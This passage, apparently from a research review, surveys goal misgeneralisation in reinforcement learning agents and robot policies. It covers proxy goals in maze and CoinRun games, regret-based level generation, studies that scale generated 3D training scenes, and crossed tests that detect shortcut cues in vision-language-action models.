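Colour as well as position could mislead the agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, it went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape earned the reward. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended, which they could have conveyed only by training with lines of other colours or with yellow objects that were not lines.

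*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite preference in a much larger test in 2026, with shape usually influencing the agents' choices more than colour did. The researchers trained one agent for each of 12 combinations of colour and shape, such as a red cross, then retrained copies of these agents on a second object. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, but the earlier one tested a single pair of objects in coarser pictures. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. The later study also used only one training run per agent and one type of network.

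The agents' choices were nonetheless orderly. For each agent, the researchers fitted a score for each object using the agent's choices in some of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although the agents had never had to choose between two objects during training.

After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first-stage object that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Each training maze contained only one object, so nothing penalized the old preference. Still, the result is a reason to introduce variety early, especially for robot policies that are first trained broadly and then tuned to a task.

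An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may have learned either to move right or to seek the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The same test showed that one agent can contain two different proxies. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stayed there. In a separate check on 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimate. Examining the critic's estimates would therefore have revealed a problem but led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior.

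In a third game, keys and chests, the agent learned a proxy goal that did not perfectly match the intended one even in training. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Varying the positions of the walls, keys and chests during training had not prevented this behavior, because the ratio of keys to chests stayed the same.

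In these games, researchers judged by eye whether the agent was pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed themselves. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, the same as for a path to the real goal, compared with 7% for a path that wandered mostly at random. The calculation has to include every goal the agent might have, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

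### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues found a less artificial case in an existing 3D agent, which other researchers had built to learn by watching others. The agent followed a partner that visited coloured spheres in the wrong order. During training, the correct order changed between episodes and the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It never received a reward for following, although an extra training task had it predict the partner's position.

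This training varied the order of the spheres and how long the partner stayed, but never whether the partner was right. Rearranging the obstacles would not have helped. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

DeepMind had already built much larger generated 3D worlds. In its XLand project (2021), a program varied the terrain, the other players and the rules, and the agent received its goal in each game. The trained agent earned some reward in every evaluation game that a person could solve, and it played hide and seek without having trained on it. Its successor, AdA (2023), adapted to unfamiliar 3D tasks about as quickly as people did. Both results concern capability. Even a large set of tasks may include none that distinguishes an agent pursuing the intended goal from one pursuing a likely proxy.

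Training can also lack variety when episodes are too short to reach some situations. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The situation that exposed the difference, a grid without monsters, arose because the agents had destroyed them, so inspecting the starting layouts would not have revealed it.

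### Letting the agent's regret choose the levels

In all these experiments, researchers knew which proxy to look for before they fixed the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a training method could find the distinguishing levels by itself. They built three maze games on 13-by-13 grids and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison.

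Domain randomization, the simplest method tested, trains the agent on successive batches of new levels drawn from a fixed distribution.

Prioritized level replay adds a store of levels, in this case 4,096 of them. The version used here alternates at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, the generator draws new levels from the same fixed mix. The agent plays them without learning, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high regret enter the store and push out levels with lower regret.
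2. In a practice round, the program picks levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. The agent plays them and learns, and the program updates its estimates.

ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a third round after each practice round. It copies the levels the agent has just practised on and makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. The agent plays the edited levels without learning, and ACCEL adds those with high regret to the store. If one level exposes a weakness, ACCEL can soon fill the store with variations on that level.

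Plain randomization led to the proxy in all three games when distinguishing levels were rare.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

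Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

The regret-based methods usually worked with lower shares of distinguishing levels. In cheese in the corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some at less, because they chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. The extra search roughly doubled the computing time in the two cheese games, although the agents learned from the same number of steps. More training could partly make up for plain randomization's disadvantage. In cheese on a dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with plain randomization gradually stopped following the proxy when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, plain randomization did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

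Developers cannot use these percentages as safety margins for another generator. In cheese on a dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included six identical grids for the dish, which made it a more prominent cue. With only one dish grid and the same levels and rewards, even plain randomization worked fairly well when distinguishing levels were rare. The required share of distinguishing levels therefore depends on how easily the network picks up the cue as well as on the scenes. This may partly explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun but not in cheese in the corner.

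### Where the search for high regret fails

The minimax regret theorem guarantees protection for any share of distinguishing levels, but it assumes an adversary that can find the worst ones. Prioritized level replay can only replay levels the generator has already produced. ACCEL was similarly limited in the main experiments because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. For example, they could move a wall but could not move the cheese out of the corner.

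Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL to make such edits. It filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even when the generator produced no such levels. This worked only because someone had given ACCEL an edit that moves the cheese. For a household robot, the equivalent would be an editing tool that can move the mug away from the sink.

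The regret estimate is another weak point. The researchers could calculate the best possible score for each of their small mazes, and ACCEL with these exact scores prevented the wrong goal at every nonzero share they tested. In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible score, so they also tested estimating regret as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its latest average.

This substitute can miss the failures it is meant to find. Suppose a robot has brought the glass every time it has visited a certain kitchen. Its best and latest scores there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. The method works only if the robot sometimes brings the mug by chance. In the game cheese in the corner, a mouse that explores will sometimes find the cheese by chance. In keys and chests, the agent must find and open the few chests quickly to score well in a distinguishing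 level, which seldom happens by luck. There, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage because ACCEL spread the levels that the faulty estimates favoured.

Training against the lowest score instead of the highest regret failed, and the agents did not learn to play even normal levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up around 80% of the store in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from the generator.

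An agent with a good average in distinguishing levels can also fail in some of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached it in more of the positions, but some of the trained agents still failed in certain ones. A tester who tried only a few positions could easily have missed these failures.

### Whether varied levels make a network easier to read

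Researchers would depend less on finding the right test scene if they could read an agent's goal from its network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the "diversity hypothesis", which holds that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun's generator rearranges whole objects such as coins, saws and enemies. The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects such objects, and much less in the layers before and after it.

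They tested the idea by training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels and asking two researchers to judge whether each feature picked out a consistent and sensible object. On average, the two judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents' success rate on new levels also rose, from about 63% to 99%. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each one lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

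The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at best. The judges disagreed: in the same 100-level agent, one rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also tried generating new pictures for the game's objects, but this did not improve a different technique, which constructs images to show what a given part of a network responds to.

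Some of the features affected behaviour. When the researchers edited the network to weaken its response to saws, the agent died on a saw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. The agent still avoided many saws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

Finding a feature that responds to an object does not show that the agent's goal is to reach that object. Hilton and colleagues' agent had a feature that responded to coins. When the agent mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. But the coin was always at the end of its training levels, so the agent may have used the coin only as a sign that the end was near. Testing whether the agent would turn back for a coin requires a level where the coin is somewhere else.

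## Training studies that vary the number of 3D scenes

CoinRun agents needed thousands of training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Robot policies trained in a few dozen generated 3D scenes have closed most of the performance gap between familiar and new scenes, partly because they start from networks already trained on large collections of images and robot movements. However, these studies mostly measure average success, which can rise without any change in what the agent is pursuing.

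The older evidence comes from agents that search a home for a named object. In 2022, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues presented ProcTHOR, which generates furnished houses from a set of rules, and used it to make 10,000 houses for training. In 2023, Khanna, Mao and colleagues released the Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD), which contains 211 detailed models of real interiors. Agents trained in 122 HSSD homes did better in scans of real buildings than agents trained in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. Adding more scenes also helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. The comparison suggests that greater realism can make up for a smaller number of scenes. It doesn't show which kind of realism mattered, because the two collections differed in floor plans, furniture, object placement and appearance.

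### From one generated scene to a hundred

A study can isolate the effect of the number of scenes only if all the scenes come from a single source. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tabletop scenes that the generator EmbodiedGen built from written task descriptions. An automatic check discarded scenes that looked physically implausible. The robot arm had to pick up a named object and place it on another, with several distractors nearby.

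Choi and colleagues used π0, the VLA that followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction in Xing and colleagues' crossed test. It had first learned from real demonstrations, more than 70% of them pick-and-place tasks. They then tuned it by reinforcement learning in simulation and rewarded it only for success. A program checked for success using the simulator's state.

The researchers randomly split 100 scenes into 50 for training and 50 for testing, and did this three times. They trained policies on the first 1, 3, 10, 25 or 50 scenes of each training half. Adding scenes added backgrounds and objects. The lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects varied in every run, so even training on one scene covered a fair range of conditions.

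| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 9.6% | – |
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

The first scene accounts for most of the improvement. Training in one scene raised success in unseen scenes by 43.6 points, and adding 49 more scenes raised it by another 24.7 points.

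The curve is nearly flat between 25 and 50 scenes, but this may reflect the amount of practice in each scene as much as the number of scenes. Every run had the same computing budget, so a policy trained on 50 scenes got about a fiftieth as much practice in each one as a policy trained on a single scene. Choi and colleagues suspect that increasing the budget along with the number of scenes would help, though they considered this impractical to test. Their results fit that explanation. With 50 training scenes, the policy failed in 19.5% of attempts in scenes it had practised in and 22.1% in new ones, so new backgrounds and objects from this generator accounted for few of the failures. Across all 100 scenes, policies trained on every scene succeeded in 78.9% of attempts, compared with 79.2% for policies trained on only half of them.

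The policies did worse in scenes from other sources. The researchers also tested them in 18 scenes with scanned household objects and in 25 scenes with objects from a different 3D generator. The best average was 62.7% in the first set, with 25 training scenes, and 63.3% in the second, with 50. These scenes were not obviously harder, since π0 before tuning did slightly better in them than in the EmbodiedGen scenes. Many of them contained kinds of objects that were missing from the training scenes, which may explain part of the drop. The 2.6-point gap therefore reflects how well the policy handles more scenes from the same generator, and is a poor guide to how well it handles other scenes.

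For comparison, Choi and colleagues tuned a policy on three hand-built scenes from an existing benchmark. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in those scenes and 36.0% in the generated ones. Policies trained on three generated scenes did much better in other generated scenes, but the same generator had made their training scenes. The 25 scenes from neither source allow a fairer comparison. In those, the policies trained on three generated scenes succeeded in 50.0% of attempts on average, and the policy trained on the three hand-built scenes succeeded in 38.4%, based on a single run.

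### Goals and skill in 240 real trials

Choi and colleagues then used a real arm to test π0 and one of the policies tuned on 100 scenes. Each policy made 10 attempts in each of 12 real scenes. π0 succeeded in 21.7% of attempts and the tuned policy in 75%. Successful attempts took an average of 11.5 seconds with π0 and 10.2 seconds with the tuned policy. *EmbodiedGen V2* repeats the study's main figures, but they come from this same experiment and don't independently confirm it.

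The researchers recorded two kinds of fault. Execution faults, such as a poor grasp or a dropped object, fell from 66.7% of trials to 18.3%. Faults in interpreting the task, such as going for the wrong object, fell from 18.3% to 6.7%. Some failed trials had both kinds of fault. The following counts are calculated from these percentages.

| Outcome in 120 trials | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
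| Success | 26 | 90 |
| Execution fault only | 72 | 22 |
| Interpretation fault only | 14 | 8 |
| Both faults | 8 | 0 |

The tuned policy failed in 64 fewer trials. Failures of execution alone fell by 50, so most of the gain was in skill. The policy also chose the wrong object less often, but failures of interpretation alone fell by only six.

Before tuning, 20 of the 22 interpretation faults occurred in four scenes where a similar object lay near the target: a fork near the spoon, a plain knife near the red one, a knife near the screwdriver, and other crockery near the blue teacup. After tuning, these faults disappeared from the teacup scene but remained in 3 of 10 attempts with the screwdriver, which was absent from the generated training scenes. This suggests that the policy had trouble telling objects apart. The trials can't show whether it also relied on a cue such as position or background,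 because they did not put such a cue in conflict with the instruction, as a crossed test would.

The real trials also give little evidence of how many scenes are needed, because Choi and colleagues compared a tuned policy with an untuned one and did not test the policy tuned on one scene on the real arm. In simulation, tuning on one scene produced nearly two thirds of the improvement.

### When more environments made little difference

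*MolmoB0T* (2026), a larger study, found that the number of environments hardly mattered. Kim and colleagues had left the effects of scale in their MolmoSpaces collection to future work, and this study examines them. The researchers used scripted motion planners to record 1.7 million demonstrations, drawing on more than 200,000 MolmoSpaces scenes, and trained a VLA called MolmoBot on them without any data from real robots. In four real settings, with 120 trials per policy, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 39.2% for the VLA π0.5, which had learned from over 10,000 hours of real data.

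MolmoBot's success shows that generated scenes can be enough for this kind of task. To find out which part of the data was responsible, the researchers trained separate policies that only had to pick up objects, and varied one thing at a time:

- Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000, with the same 5,000 environments and the same objects, improved performance predictably.
- Increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100, with 50,000 demonstrations in each case, improved performance in simulation. On the real robot, the benefit soon levelled off.
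- Increasing the number of environments, again with 50,000 demonstrations, had little effect in simulation or in reality.

The real-robot results in these comparisons are imprecise. The researchers tested each policy 30 times, with six objects in one room. A robot that succeeds in 15 of 30 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from more environments. The simulated tests are stronger evidence, and the number of environments made no consistent difference there either.

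*MolmoB0T* offers three explanations. First, picking up an object depends more on its shape than on the room around it. Second, the policy's image network had already learned from a huge range of pictures and stayed fixed during training. Third, each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set included many backgrounds. The researchers suggest testing smaller sets before drawing a firm conclusion.

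These findings are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues. Each new scene in the tabletop study brought both new objects and a new background, so its curve shows their combined effect. MolmoBot's researchers separated the two effects and found that objects mattered more, at least in simulation. The tabletop curve was also steepest between 1 and 10 scenes and almost flat after 25, so a comparison that starts with a collection of multi-room houses may begin on the flat part. In addition, one group used reinforcement learning and the other used imitation learning.

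The number of scenes also depends on how researchers count them. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,500 training kitchens by combining each of 50 floor plans with each of 50 styles of fixtures, appliances and surfaces. The floor plans imitate those of 50 real American homes from property listings. A robot that trains in all 2,500 kitchens therefore sees only 50 floor plans. However, pairing every style with every floor plan has the advantage that the robot cannot infer the layout from the style, as it might in 2,500 unrelated kitchens.

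Training on more tasks in each kitchen could also make it harder for a model to infer the task from the kitchen alone. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained a VLA on demonstrations of either 50 or 300 tasks, then tuned it with 50 demonstrations of each target task. In the ten kitchens used for the tuning demonstrations, the average success rate was 34.7% with 50 initial training tasks and 40.0% with 300. The gain was greatest on 16 multi-step tasks that neither initial set included, where success rose from 23.8% to 32.3%. The larger set also held about six times as many demonstrations, so task variety may not explain the whole gain. The researchers did not test whether the VLA relied less on the kitchen to identify the task.

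In the same experiment, adding 1,615 hours of machine-generated demonstrations to the 300-task set lowered the average success rate from 40.0% to 35.9%, and success on the 16 new tasks fell to 22.7%. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of the generated movements. The added demonstrations also covered only 60 tasks, all single skills such as opening a drawer, so they may have shifted training away from longer tasks. Simulated data still helped when combined with real data. A real arm trained on 140 real demonstrations of four kitchen tasks succeeded in 61.8% of trials, and adding simulated data raised this to 79.8%.

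### The same number of scenes from different sources

Researchers can also keep the number of scenes fixed and change the generator. *SAGE* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) presents a generator in which a language model places, moves and removes objects until the scene passes two checks. A vision-language model checks for missing or misplaced items, and a physics simulator checks whether anything falls or collides. The system then makes variants of a scene by changing the target objects' positions and appearance or rebuilding the room around them.

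Xia and colleagues trained policies by imitation on two tasks. They recorded over 28,000 demonstrations of putting a mug in a bowl, with 264 different objects, and nearly 50,000 demonstrations of a mobile robot carrying a can of cola from one table to another, in 50 scenes. Success rose steadily as they added data, but the number of demonstrations rose along with the number of objects or scenes, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of more demonstrations.

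The comparison of generators is more informative. It includes imitations of two earlier systems, both of which leave out the physics check and take objects from a library instead of generating them. The second imitation also replaces the language model's decisions with a fixed sequence of steps. With the same number of scenes and demonstrations, the three generators led to very different results on the cola task.

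| Source of training scenes | Tested in first imitation's scenes | Tested in second imitation's scenes | Tested in SAGE scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First imitation | 13.2% | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Second imitation | 13.5% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| SAGE | 39.1% | 24.7% | 46.0% |

The SAGE policy did best in every set of test scenes, including those from the generators used to train the other policies, so its advantage does not come only from familiarity with the test scenes. Its success rate in the SAGE test scenes was close to that of its teacher, a motion planner with full knowledge of those scenes, which succeeded in 52.8% of attempts. The comparison does not show whether the physics check or the newly generated objects mattered more. The SAGE tests covered only three unseen scenes, though with 90 starting arrangements in each, and the researchers did not try the policies on a real robot.

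In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) compared generated houses with real homes as training environments. Their generator uses an image model to show how a group of furniture, such as a table and its chairs, might be arranged, then converts the picture into a 3D arrangement without collisions. They trained agents to find named objects in 40, 80 or 120 houses from each of four sources, always for two million steps. They then tested the agents on 1,000 searches in scans of 36 other real homes, where an untrained agent succeeded in 29.7% of searches.

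| Source of training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of real homes | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Generated, with furniture moved at random | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Generated, with furniture placed by a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Generated, with furniture arranged from pictures | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Tripling the number of houses from 40 to 120 changed the results by less than a point in every row, and for real homes the results got slightly worse. With 1,000 test searches, the sampling error of a single success rate is about 1.5 points, so the table gives no good evidence that 120 houses are better than 40, whether real or generated. The source of the houses made a larger difference, up to about three points. All of these gains are small because the agent only learns where to search next. The researchers did not retrain the parts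 of the system that recognize objects and build the map.

Agents trained in generated houses surprisingly did better in a test on real homes than agents trained in scans of real homes. One likely reason is that the generated houses were easier to practise in. With 80 training houses, 91.9% of searches in the generated houses ended because the agent decided to stop, compared with 75.0% in the real scans. The agent therefore completed more searches in the same number of steps. With longer training, the agents trained in real scans might have caught up.

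Moving the furniture at random removed most of the advantage. Random placement often blocked part of the floor, so the largest area an agent could walk through covered 86.7% of the walkable floor on average, compared with 98.4% in the original houses. It also destroyed patterns in real homes that help an agent search, such as chairs around a table.

Breaking patterns in training scenes can also remove useful ones. If mugs are usually near the sink, an agent looking for a mug should start there, but it should not bring back a glass just because the glass was by the sink. A generator that scatters everything at random discourages that mistake, but it also removes the reason to learn to search near the sink first. A better set of scenes would keep mugs near sinks in most homes and include enough exceptions, with other objects by the sink, for the agent to learn to check what it has found.

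### Making the scenes harder

Making small, deliberate changes to a scene can matter more than adding more scenes of the same kind. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took an agent that could already search for objects from a written description and tuned it in 120 generated rooms. Its success rate in real homes, with kinds of objects it had not searched for during tuning, barely changed, going from 48.26% to 48.57%.

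The training rooms were too open. In 99.2% of the training searches, the agent could see the target at some point during one full turn on the spot, compared with only 41.1% in the real test homes. An agent that looked around once and walked to what it saw would therefore have done well in training, but that strategy fails in most real homes.

The researchers then generated the 120 rooms again with a group of tall wardrobes inside, which meant a full turn no longer revealed the target in 16.4% of searches. Success in real homes rose to 49.50%, and was 48.34% when they kept the wardrobes but scattered the other furniture at random. After they removed test searches with wrongly labelled targets, the agent tuned on the rooms with wardrobes was two percentage points ahead of the untuned agent. These differences are still close to the sampling error, but are consistent with the idea that scenes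 help when they penalize a strategy that would fail later.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a system that adjusts difficulty automatically. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) builds city scenes in a game engine, and other language models learn to navigate them. The navigating models learn by storing notes about past attempts and retrieving the relevant ones later, while their network weights stay fixed. This is quite different from how the robot policies above were trained.

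In one experiment, the researchers spread a fixed total of 200 practice episodes over 1 to 30 environments. With the largest model they tested, success in new scenes was 5.5 points higher with 30 environments than with one. The model had at most about seven episodes in each of the 30 environments, so variety evidently made up for the lack of repetition. In a separate experiment with 1,200 practice episodes, memory raised the same model's success at reaching a given type of object from 22.56% to 31.59%.

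In another experiment, a smaller model wrote rules for itself after each failure, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. Whenever the model's recent success rate passed a threshold, the system lengthened the routes, made the starting direction less favourable and added obstacles. After 500 episodes, the model succeeded in 90% of trials on a separate navigation test. It reached 72% when the difficulty was fixed at medium, and 50% without any practice.

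Unlike the regret-based training in the maze games, this system varies only a few properties that its developers chose beforehand. It would therefore reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal only if one of those properties happened to distinguish that goal from the right one. Agents are unlikely to learn a wrong goal in these tasks, because they receive the direction and distance to the goal at every step and so have little reason to rely on a landmark that usually stands near it.

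### What an average over more scenes can hide

When one generator's scenes are split at random, the training and test scenes share the same regularities. If the object to be lifted were always the smallest one on the table, a policy that lifts the smallest object could improve from 53.2% to 77.9% in unseen scenes, just as a policy that follows the instruction could. Both would be learning to grasp better and to cope with unfamiliar backgrounds. Similarly, CoinRun agents reached nearly every coin in new levels as long as the coins stayed at the end.

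Rare exceptions do not change this much in collections of the size that robot researchers use. Suppose 1% of a generator's scenes separate the proxy from the goal. The chance that a set of 50 training scenes contains none of them is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. A whole collection of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none, in which case no split into training and test scenes could reveal the problem. If the 50 test scenes did include one, a policy that always failed there would lose at most 2 points on the average. In the tabletop study, results already varied by about a point between runs with different sets of 50 scenes.

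Scenes from another source are a better test only if they lack the regularity found in the training scenes, such as mugs being near sinks. Two generators may both use a language model to decide where things belong in a kitchen, and so place them similarly. Scans of real homes may also have the same regularity, because people tend to keep mugs near sinks.

Some tasks can also hide that a robot has learned the wrong goal. The instruction in the cola task never changes, so the task doesn't test whether the robot would fetch something else on request. The tabletop study varied the instructions and recorded when the robot went for the wrong object, so its results are more useful for detecting a wrong goal than a success rate alone.

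None of these studies varied the share of 3D scenes that separate a proxy from the goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with mazes. The tabletop set-up would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train each policy on 50 scenes with the same amount of practice, and put the named object in the same part of the table in all but 0, 1, 5 or 25 of them. In those exceptions, a distractor would go there instead. The researchers would then count how often each policy reaches for the distractor in new scenes.

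## Tests that change one cue at a time

A crossed test can expose a wrong goal that an average over many scenes would hide, because the instruction and the cue call for different actions. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a mug in white kitchens and a spoon in wooden ones. A crossed test of this robot has four steps:

1. The tester picks two tasks (mug and spoon) and two cues (white and wooden kitchens).
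2. The robot trains only on matched pairs, so it never practises fetching a mug in a wooden kitchen.
3. The tester tries the matched pairs, to find out how well the robot does each task under familiar conditions.
4. The tester swaps the pairs. With both objects within reach, the robot has to fetch the mug in a wooden kitchen and the spoon in a white one. The tester records how often it succeeds and, separately, how often it goes for the object that belonged to that kitchen in training.

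Each trial is scored as a success, a shortcut or neither. The table gives the scores that four simple behaviours would produce.

| What the robot does | Success in matched trials | Success in crossed trials | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the kitchen | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gets lost when the pairing is new | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always fetches the mug | 50% | 50% | 50% |

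Crossed success is low both for a robot that follows the kitchen cue and for one that gets lost, so the shortcut rate is needed to distinguish them. The shortcut rate isn't enough by itself, because a robot that gets lost can score as low as one that follows the instruction.

Real models differ in the same ways. *When Listening Becomes Easier* reports crossed tests in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The two tasks involved bowls in different places, and each had its own camera viewpoint in training. A trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl position. The researchers trained each model three times and ran 80 crossed trials each time.

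SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 10% of the crossed trials, and π0 succeeded in none. π0 took the shortcut 99% of the time, reaching for the place that went with the viewpoint, while SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA had succeeded in 62% of matched trials, so it could do the tasks but mostly failed when they were paired with the other viewpoint. It needs training on each task from more camera positions, whereas π0 needs training in which the viewpoint doesn't reveal the task.

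Shortcut rates in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because an arm that closed its gripper at random would be nearer to the wrong position about half the time.

### Viewpoints that gave the task away

Xing and colleagues designed this viewpoint test to find out which properties of the training data lead to shortcuts. They took ten LIBERO tasks that differ only in where the bowl starts, split them into two groups, and gave each group its own range of camera angles. They trained π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction.

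All three models took fewer shortcuts when the researchers widened the range of angles within each group or moved the two ranges closer together. Adding more bowl positions to each group helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. The shortcut usually faded before the policy began to succeed, so a partly improved policy behaved like SmolVLA, neither following the camera nor completing the task. The researchers chose camera settings around the point where behaviour changed, so the results show which changes help but not how common shortcuts are in ordinary training data.

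Adding viewpoints could also lower success. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in crossed trials fell to zero. The mutual-information analysis would predict this drop, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

In the real-arm version, where π0 had followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, the researchers used two cameras and two objects, a bag of tissues and a bag of snacks. Both bags lay on the table in every demonstration. The 20 demonstrations targeting the tissues used only the left camera, and the 20 targeting the snacks used only the right. People watched videos of the crossed trials and gave each a score of 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement, or 0 for an attempt at the instructed task, successful or not.

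| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success in crossed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, shown from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic images of each bag from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the third object, the training data paired each viewpoint with two tasks, and only the instruction distinguished them. π0 then followed the instruction, even though the data still had no right-camera demonstrations of moving the tissues and no left-camera demonstrations of moving the snacks.

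The synthetic images came from a model that redraws a photograph from a new angle. Each crossed pairing had ten trials, so the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. These counts are enough to show that the third object helped, but not that it helped more than the synthetic images did. The third object also came with extra real demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from the additional training data.

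In another real-world experiment, either the viewpoint or the tablecloth was enough to tell whether the task involved a banana or a watermelon. The researchers used image editing to swap the fruits between the recorded scenes, and the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25.

Shortcuts also appear when nobody has planted a cue. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separately gathered datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a can of cola instead, which was a task from a different dataset in the collection. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. In one dataset, people moving around changed the background, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. The researchers could not determine which features the policies relied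 on.

### Different models trained on the same demonstrations

Xing and colleagues traced shortcuts to the structure of the data and left open whether a different model would resist them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* kept the demonstrations the same and replaced SmolVLA's backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside it, with three others. The replacements generally did worse. The version with the backbone used in π0 was the most prone to shortcuts. Another backbone had the best average score on general vision-language tests, but the robot policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

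Earlier training on robot movements also seemed to help. Without it, SmolVLA took shortcuts in 17% of crossed trials on average, but the standard deviation across the three training runs was 28 percentage points. Testing only one trained copy could therefore be misleading.

To estimate shortcut use without running the robot, the researchers compare the model's internal representations of the action it is about to take. Let $h(x)$ be the representation for a crossed situation $x$, such as the instruction for task A with the viewpoint of task B. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average representation for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the pair with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

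$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

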